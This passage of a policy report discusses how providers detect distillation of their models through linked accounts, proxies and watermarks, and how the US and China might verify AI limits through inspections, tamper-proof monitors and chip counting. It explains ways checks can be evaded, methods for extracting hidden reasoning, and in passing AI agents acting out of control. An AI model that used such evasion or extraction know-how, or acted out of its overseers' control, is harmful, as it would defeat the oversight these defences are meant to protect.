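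Limits on outgoing data are no better at detecting this copying. At four bytes a token, 28.8 billion tokens come to about 115 gigabytes, or 2.6 gigabytes a day. That is about 0.25 per cent of the traffic of a provider that sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day.

The provider's main task is therefore to work out which accounts belong together. Anthropic and the US agencies describe several signals, but each can have an innocent explanation:

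| Signal | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| Many accounts share a payment method or similar registration details | A university or employer is paying for its people |
| Many accounts use the same internet addresses | The customers share an office network or a proxy |
| Thousands of nearly identical prompts concentrate on one skill | A company is running one template over its own documents, or a researcher is testing the model |
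| Accounts start and stop together | A customer's software is spreading out its workload |
| New accounts go straight to maximum use | A business has moved an existing product from another provider |

A single match is weak evidence because there are so many accounts to compare. A provider with a million accounts has about 500 billion pairs of them. If two unrelated accounts share a feature once in a million pairs, the provider will find about 500,000 coincidental matches. If it also requires a second, independent feature that is equally rare, it should expect less than one. In practice the features are often related. Colleagues tend to share an office network, a company card and working hours, so three matches between their accounts may be little stronger evidence than one.

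### From a group of accounts to a company

Much of the traffic from China passes through "transfer stations", grey-market proxies that resell access to American models and hide where requests come from. According to Lawfare, their users include professors, students, software developers and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. A shared payment card or address may therefore identify the reseller but not who wrote the prompts. If the provider attributed all 20,000 accounts to one AI company, it would wrongly attribute other customers' requests to that company.

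To identify the company behind a proxy, the provider has to separate the proxy's traffic by content, then look for requests that contain traces of a particular employer. Records from a second provider help, because anyone copying models usually wants answers from several of them. Anthropic says other providers confirmed some of its findings. The agencies want companies to share this information routinely, but SecureWorld notes that they did not say who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have.

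Anthropic could make its accusations more convincing by letting an outside examiner read the original logs on its premises and repeat the analysis, without publishing customers' prompts. It could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's logs with a notary, to prove later that nobody had edited them since. Outside checks matter because Anthropic sells competing models, supports tighter export controls, and holds nearly all the evidence for its own complaint.

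A provider can block suspicious requests on much weaker evidence than it would need to accuse someone publicly, but its mistakes affect real customers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent for its newest safeguards. That could still mean up to 10,000 wrongly flagged requests in every ten million honest ones. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests since 24 September, so an innocent customer may have to pay for a refusal.

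The agencies recommend going further and secretly giving worse answers to suspected copiers. Telling them would let them switch to another account. The Next Web objects that a customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers with no way of knowing. A provider could reduce the harm by degrading answers only when several independent signals point to copying, and by reviewing those cases regularly.

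### Have the safeguards reduced copying?

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that harvested data fell by around 90 to 99 per cent. The company now stops new customers from altering earlier parts of conversations, which can be used to extract hidden reasoning, and prevents older models from reading the reasoning of newer ones. OpenAI reports that the average success rate of simulated attacks on its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

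Both companies measured their own defences. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so its figure would fall whether copiers stopped or found a method it could not detect. Copiers could switch to another provider or buy conversations that other people have already had with the model. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying conversations as harder to prevent. The reported delay at Z.AI is some outside evidence that the defences work, but it comes from one anonymous source.

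### Signs in the finished model

An investigator who has no account records can still test the suspected student model's answers. If they resemble the teacher's, the student has probably learned from the teacher's text, but its developer may have obtained that text lawfully. People have posted many AI answers on the web, and researchers publish collections of them for training. A model trained on web pages can therefore pick up another model's phrases and mistakes even if its developer never queried that model.

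A similarity can also pass through the models of several companies. Anysphere, the American developer of the Cursor coding tool, built its main model on one from Moonshot AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. If Moonshot did train on Claude's answers, Cursor's model might show traces of Claude even though Anysphere had no part in collecting those answers.

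If another developer's model calls itself Claude, that is weak evidence that it was distilled from Claude. Suppose 60 per cent of models distilled from Claude sometimes do this, and so do 20 per cent of models that were only trained on web text about Claude. If investigators had put the chance of distillation at 10 per cent, this should raise their estimate to 25 per cent. A model that gives its own name is even weaker evidence against distillation, because a copier can delete every training example that contains the word "Claude" or instruct the student model to use another name.

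Marks placed in the answers could provide much better evidence. One design uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. In 1,000 tokens of unmarked text, about 500 should come from the favoured half, with a standard deviation of about 16. The chance of 600 or more is less than one in a billion.

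A student trained on marked answers may pick up a weaker form of the same preference. Suppose it chooses favoured tokens 51 per cent of the time. In 1,000 tokens the excess is 10, well within the usual variation. In 90,000 tokens it is 900, six times the usual variation of 150, and the odds against this happening by chance are again about a billion to one. Real text contains repetition, which makes chance matches more common than this calculation assumes, so the examiner should run the same count on models that cannot have seen the answers.

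If the provider marks every customer's answers with one key, the marked text will spread across the web and the result will again be ambiguous. A separate key for each group of accounts it suspects would be better. If a new model then shows a mark that only one group received, the provider has linked those accounts to that model, which neither the logs nor a resemblance between the models can do alone. The group's operator might still have sold the answers to someone else, and a copier can weaken the mark by having another model reword the answers. Anthropic's February accusations did not include such a test.

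### Bills and sanctions

The United States has threatened penalties for distillation, but by mid-October 2026 it had not added anyone to the Entity List for it, according to Zhou (2026), *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote on 23 July that sanctions and listings would be "on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation became theft. When Reuters asked about the subject on 17 November, the Commerce Department referred it to earlier statements, including Bessent's. BIS listed a unit of Alibaba later that month, but because of the risk of chip diversion.

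Congress has not passed a law on distillation either. On 15 November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging it to pass H.R. 8283, a House bill meant to deter the theft of American models. Two House members introduced another bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act, on 22 October, and it went to the House science committee. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) define distillation attacks with industry and develop voluntary standards for preventing them. The bill sets no deadline for the standards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

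NIST's definition of an attack would largely determine what a verifier had to prove. If an attack means collecting answers through false identities, the provider's records could prove it. If it means training a competing model on those answers, the verifier would also need the copier's training data, or a mark that had survived in the finished model.

An Entity List designation would punish a company more than it would prevent further copying. The companies accused of distillation already had no permission to use Claude, and allegedly gained access through resellers and false accounts. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models, so a mistaken listing could harm both countries.

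## Verification between rival states

The United States decides alone what its export controls cover, and a foreign company that refuses a check can lose its supply of chips. Under an agreement between the United States and China, each side would inspect the other, and Chinese inspectors would expect to enter American data centres. Both sides would therefore have to accept the inspection methods.

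Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute note that such an agreement may be unnecessary for a while if export controls preserve the American lead and American developers guard their weights very well. The United States could then regulate the most advanced models through its own laws, but this would no longer work if someone stole a leading model.

### What an honest inspection gives away

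If two states agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the most convincing check is to repeat parts of a declared training run. To do this, the inspector needs the developer's code, data and saved weights. Repeating even one interval from the last week of training requires her to load an almost finished model. Testing 59 intervals out of 1,000 saves a lot of computing but doesn't make the weights any safer, because every saved copy contains the whole model.

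Less intrusive checks also create security risks. A rival can use a list of data centres to choose targets for spying or, in a war, for missile strikes. A detailed recording of a chip's power use or magnetic field may reveal the design of the model running on it.

Scher and Thiergart emphasise that physical access can often replace technology that isn't ready yet. That is encouraging for governments that need an agreement soon, but it makes the secrecy problem worse, because a state that can't offer a trustworthy monitoring device has to allow more visits instead.

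### Equipment that both sides can examine

One way to protect secrets during an inspection is to have a machine take the measurements and show the inspector only the conclusion. Arms control engineers call this an information barrier. In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on one that would measure the plutonium in a closed container and show only whether it met an agreed description. They built prototypes but never used them under a treaty.

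Limiting an inspector to yes-or-no answers protects model weights very well. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, and a one-terabyte model contains 8 × 10¹² bits, so an inspector would need about eight trillion answers to extract it. But an inspector could learn a smaller secret, such as which of a million possible settings a developer used, with 20 well-chosen questions, because each answer halves the possibilities and 2²⁰ is just over a million. The two sides therefore have to agree in advance on the questions as well as the form of the answers.

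Both sides also have to trust the device. The host will worry that it secretly records more than it shows, while the inspectors will worry that the host has rigged it to approve everything. They could deal with this by building a batch together and picking some at random to take apart. Suppose they build 20 monitors, and the inspectors take 10 home to dismantle while the other 10 go into the host's data centre. If the host had secretly altered five of the 20, the inspectors would have a 98 per cent chance of picking at least one. If it had altered only one, they would have a 50 per cent chance. The host could also take a few apart to look for hidden transmitters. This assumes that each side would recognise an alteration, which is difficult if it is a few extra circuits inside a processor.

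Once installed, the device needs a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. Scher and Thiergart describe a stronger version called FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). A secure processor next to the AI chip could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it can communicate with. The enclosure could destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

To check a training run by repeating parts of it, the two sides would need a computer that neither could secretly control. Baker and colleagues propose small clusters that both sides can physically secure. The size of the cluster depends on how often the developer saves the weights. For a run of 10²⁶ operations divided into 1,000 intervals, repeating 59 of them within a month would take nearly 6,000 H100s at 40 per cent of full speed. With 10,000 intervals, repeating 59 would take fewer than 600 chips, but the developer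 would have to store 10,000 copies of the weights, or about 10,000 terabytes for a one-terabyte model.

A neutral country could host the cluster, but holding leading models from both China and the United States would make it an extremely attractive target for every other intelligence service. It may be safer to put the cluster inside the inspected developer's site, with guards from both sides. Data could enter the cluster, but only the verdict could leave it, and the storage drives would always stay on site.

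Counting chips is much easier to reconcile with secrecy. An inspector needs to see serial numbers and get signed replies from chips she picks, so the host can cover the screens and keep her away from the software. This is a form of managed access, in which the host hides whatever the inspector doesn't need to see. Timing a chip's replies to a landmark server reveals even less.

### Six layers of checks

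Baker and colleagues reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts to find out how states could verify compliance with rules on AI. They propose six largely independent layers of verification, three of them technical and three dependent on people. Their scheme concentrates on large-scale computing, so the last column below is an inference from how each layer works.

| Layer | How it would work | What it needs or lacks | Use against theft of weights |
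|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip keeps a trustworthy record of its work for confidential analysis | Openly published, well-tested designs, and manufacturers willing to adopt them | Can stop the machine's owner from reading the weights |
| Network taps | A device examined by both sides reads the data passing between chips and compares it with the declared work | Suitable taps, trusted clusters and a reliable way to analyse the traffic | Could notice a copy leaving over a monitored cable |
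| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help show that declared work accounts for all the chips' time | Tamper-proof enclosures and better predictions of power use | Very little, since copying a file hardly affects a chip's power use |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report certain violations privately | People who know of a violation and dare to report it | Useful if someone involved comes forward |
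| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Access to the right people, who may lie successfully | Useful if inspectors find someone who knows |
| National intelligence | Agencies recruit spies, intercept messages and break into networks | No consent from the other side, but its findings are hard for others to check | Could find a stolen copy abroad |

Baker and colleagues designed the layers so that each, if fully developed, could verify compliance alone. They think the three layers that depend on people are closest to ready, because whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology. They expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. That work would include running pilot projects and paying experts to attack the designs.

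Engineers could add some types of network taps and sensors to existing machines, which would be far less expensive than replacing every insecure AI chip with one that has built-in security features. But a tap or sensor can only monitor the chips it is attached to, so somebody still has to find the undeclared ones.

Unlike training a model, copying one takes only hours and needs no AI chips, so spies and whistleblowers are likely to be more useful against theft than an elaborate system for tracking chip time.

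### Limiting the connection between chips

Scher and Thiergart cover much of the same material but organize it by policy goal: locating AI chips, confirming that known data centres aren't running large training jobs, and checking that a test of a model is genuine. They assume strong political support and an opponent with a state's resources.

If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart think one version of FlexHEG could be designed and tested in less than two years and then added to existing chips. Most of their other proposals need years of research. To test a foreign model, they suggest running it in a trusted execution environment with software both sides have approved, but they doubt current chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

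One especially favoured proposal is a simple physical limit on communication between chips. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, which could exchange data quickly within their group but only slowly with the outside. Each group could still run models that answer customers' questions, but training a large model across groups would be very inefficient.

Suppose each group's outside connection is limited to 10 Mbit/s. If the group produces 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, its answers take up 3.2 Mbit/s, so the connection is fast enough. In training, the groups would have to exchange adjustments to the weights. For a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes per adjustment, that is 2 terabytes each time:

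1.6 × 10¹³ bits ÷ 10⁷ bits per second = 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days

Even if engineers compressed the adjustments a hundredfold, one exchange would take more than four hours, and a run that needed 10,000 exchanges would last about five years. Methods that exchange data less often would shorten the run, and Scher and Thiergart expect better distributed training to make verification harder in general.

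The restriction would also help protect weights, because a one-terabyte model takes more than nine days to send at 10 Mbit/s. Inspectors wouldn't have to see any code, but they would need to check the cables and make sure nobody had added another connection.

Scher and Thiergart also propose keeping a model's weights inside one heavily secured data centre and monitoring everything the model does there. An agreement about how states use a model means little if copies are running elsewhere. Their most speculative idea is to train AI systems to refuse work that would violate an international agreement. They think a few years of research could probably achieve this for current systems, but it could be extremely difficult for more capable ones. A thief could also retrain a stolen model so that it no longer refuses.

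Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective, while Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear. Baker and colleagues' caution seems more justified for a small secret operation than for a training project that hundreds of people know about.

### Three checks that each catch half

Layers help only if they fail for different reasons. Take a hypothetical state that is secretly training a banned model. A network tap, a power sensor and a whistleblower programme each have a 50 per cent chance of exposing it. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is:

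0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125

Together they therefore catch 87.5 per cent of such violations.

Now suppose the state may have one deception that defeats all three, such as doing the work at an undeclared site with a small, loyal staff. If each check still catches half of all violations on average, the combined figure depends on how often the shared deception works:

| How often one deception defeats all three | Success of each check otherwise | Violations caught by at least one |
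|---|---|---|
| Never | 50% | 87.5% |
| 20% of cases | 62.5% | 76% |
| 40% of cases | 83% | 60% |
| 50% of cases | 100% | 50% |

Adding more checks of the same kind won't catch violations hidden by a deception that defeats them all. If the deception works in 40 per cent of cases, even a hundred checks will catch no more than 60 per cent of violations. It would be better to spend the money on a method the deception doesn't affect, such as tracking new chips from the factory.

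More checks also mean more false alarms. If each of the three checks independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an honest state in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 per cent. Requiring two checks to agree before anyone makes an accusation would cut the risk of a false accusation to 0.7 per cent, but would catch only 50 per cent of violations. A sensible compromise is to let one alarm trigger an inspection and to require a second kind of evidence before any penalty.

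### Nuclear and chemical inspections

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enriching uranium for a weapon, partly in other buildings at the same site. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice.

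The lesson applies well to chips, which are physical objects made by a few factories, and an agreement that covered only declared data centres would repeat the mistake. It applies badly to model weights. Nuclear inspectors can swab a surface and find microscopic particles of uranium long after someone has moved the equipment, but a deleted file leaves no such residue. A secret copy of a model also needs only a storage drive, while a secret enrichment plant needs many machines and specialised materials.

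Chemical-weapons inspectors have more experience of protecting an innocent host's secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, a member state can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another. The host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals relevant to the treaty, so the inspectors don't learn a company's recipes.

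Inspectors can check a chemical plant without learning its trade secrets because the secrets and the evidence of a violation are usually different things. A company can hide its recipe for a pesticide while inspectors test for nerve agent. In an AI data centre, the weights may be both the company's most valuable secret and what inspectors need to test, so hiding them would prevent the test. The nearest equivalent is a sealed device that runs the test and reports only the result.

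The convention's timetable is also too slow for finding stolen model weights. A host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before admitting them to the site. To remove 100,000 chips in that time, with eight in each server, the host would have to carry out about 116 servers an hour, and the inspectors are allowed to monitor vehicles leaving. But in the same 108 hours, the host could send out more than 48 terabytes of weights over a 1 Gbit/s connection and then erase the originals.

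No state requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments may have feared retaliation, or embarrassment if inspectors found nothing. An AI agreement with a similar right of inspection could have the same problem. Routine inspections at randomly chosen sites would probably be more useful, because no government has to accuse another to start one.

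### What to do about a breach

Avellar and Grunewald stress that verification only detects violations, so a government also needs to investigate and respond. It can choose from several responses, which differ greatly in how much it has to prove:

| Response | What the government needs | Main weakness against a rival state |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | A reason to ask | The other side can deny everything and destroy evidence |
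| Refusing a licence | Doubts about the buyer or the intended use | Has little effect on a buyer that can do without the chips |
| Blacklisting | Evidence of a risk | The company may buy through others |
| Sanctions | A legal basis and enough evidence to name someone | May provoke retaliation |
| Criminal prosecution | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | The suspect may never leave China |

BIS can fine foreign resellers on its own authority, but the Justice Department has to indict a foreign suspect, and usually extradite him, before it can put him on trial. The United States has no extradition treaty with China. An indictment can still make travel risky for the suspect and put the evidence on record, as in the Super Micro case.

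Refusing export licences may already put less pressure on China than it did. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200 as Chinese companies try to build their own chip industry. He thinks they are many years behind. If he is right, they are giving up better chips for now to avoid depending on American licences.

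Penalties also expose the country that imposes them to retaliation. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures after the November 2026 chip rule. China could restrict rare earth exports again, and its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November.

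The amount of evidence a government requires should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that blacklisting an innocent company does three times as much harm as leaving a real violation unanswered. The government should then blacklist only if it is more than 75 per cent sure. In the earlier hypothetical case, a match on a weight test with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate meant a 65 per cent chance that the model was stolen. That wouldn't justify blacklisting, but it would be ample reason to ask questions or request a second test, since doing so causes little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

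A chip with a remote off switch could allow a much faster response, but it would also give whoever controlled the switch a great deal of power over the other side. Baker and colleagues advise caution with tools that both verify and enforce, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action. If one of those parties is the accused state, it can veto any action against itself. A majority vote among other countries would avoid the veto, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let others switch off its data centres.

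No response can undo a theft of weights, but sanctions can reduce the profit from a stolen model and may discourage the next theft.

### Proving a case with secret evidence

The best evidence of a breach may come from intelligence agencies, which can expose their capabilities by revealing it. In February 1993, the IAEA showed its board American satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites that North Korea had not declared. The board called for access to the sites, but North Korea refused and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The photographs helped convince other governments but also gave them some idea of how much American satellites could detect.

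A state that publicized evidence of stolen weights would usually be more likely to lose its source than one that publicized satellite images. If the United States announced that it had seen a stolen model on a Chinese military server, China would know that someone had broken into the server or recruited an insider. It could close the network within hours and arrest any insider.

A government can sometimes use secret evidence to find other evidence it is free to show. After a tip about a data centre, it could request an ordinary inspection there. After a tip about a stolen model, investigators could work out which public service to query or which company's payments to trace. The government could also show the original evidence privately to a few allies. That protects the source better, but China would have no reason to accept a verdict based on evidence it hadn't seen.

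### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed to discuss the risks of AI, but their governments have not announced an agreement to limit AI. After their May 2026 summit, Beijing confirmed plans for a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. In July, Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda for the next summit, in Washington in September.

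The published results of that summit were narrower. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports both steps but uses the term "artificial intelligence".

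The announcement left out most of what the channel would need to work. It did not say which incidents would trigger a call or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that the announcement also did not name the agencies that would run the channel. Before the summit, Bessent had mentioned AI agents acting out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

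Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. This is a much milder form of the conflict between inspection and secrecy, since even a warning about a runaway agent could reveal what a developer's newest model can do.

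On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips. Xi called for cooperation on safety risks and human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet.

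The most specific commitment came out the next day, when Bessent told CNBC the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. No written statement from the talks included this commitment, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

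The pledge would be very hard to verify. An inspector would need to know what counts as a major operation, what "involved" means, and whether an officer considered the machine's recommendation or simply pressed a button. The records that might show this are among either military's most secret. The pledge may still have some value as a norm that officers on both sides can cite.

None of these public accounts lists verification of AI limits or the security of model weights on the agenda. Either topic could come up in the exchange on testing methods, but neither government has announced that it will. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

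### Keeping weights from criminals and terrorists

The American and Chinese governments share an interest in keeping dangerous models away from groups that neither controls. A criminal gang with a stolen American model could attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one. The South China Morning Post reports that both governments worry about terrorists and gangs misusing AI, and Bessent's remarks about cyberattacks suggest the same.

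Rival states could work to keep model weights from criminals without inspecting each other. Each already has reason to guard its own developers, and they could exchange general advice on vetting staff, restricting access and limiting outgoing data. Most of RAND's measures against criminals are public, so sharing them would reveal little. The two sides wouldn't have to discuss the defences they use against each other's intelligence services.

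Rival states could also set up a warning system for stolen weights. After a theft, the model's developer could send out digital fingerprints of the file and of each layer, and companies in both countries could search their servers for a match. The search would miss a copy in which every layer had been changed, but it might catch a careless customer who had bought the original file. The developer's government would have to admit the theft to its main rival, and it might do so only if the model were dangerous enough.

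Open-weight models complicate this shared interest. Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers publish the weights of some of their best models, so criminals can download them. American officials would have little reason to help protect closed Chinese models from criminals while comparable ones were publicly available. China's draft restrictions on AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure might reduce this problem if the government adopts them and applies them to published models.

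Mistrust is a bigger obstacle to anything that requires inspections. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about back doors in its chips, and Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept a monitoring system that relied on the same company's secret keys. American officials would have the same objection to Huawei's chips. The US government has publicly accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models on an industrial scale, so it would probably be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors near the weights. BIS has also been unable to make surprise end-use checks in China, even on goods that American companies sold there lawfully.

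Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that U.S.-China relations allow, VOA reported. The United States leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. If that is right, China may see a limit on training as a way to preserve the American lead, and the United States may see an inspection as a chance for China to catch up.

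History gives some grounds for more optimism. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union, though rivals, agreed to let each other's inspectors watch the gates of a missile factory in each country. But those inspectors could count missiles without learning how to build them, and they could not steal one. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to start by counting chips at a few declared sites, while engineers from both countries tried to build a sealed device that could test a model without revealing it.
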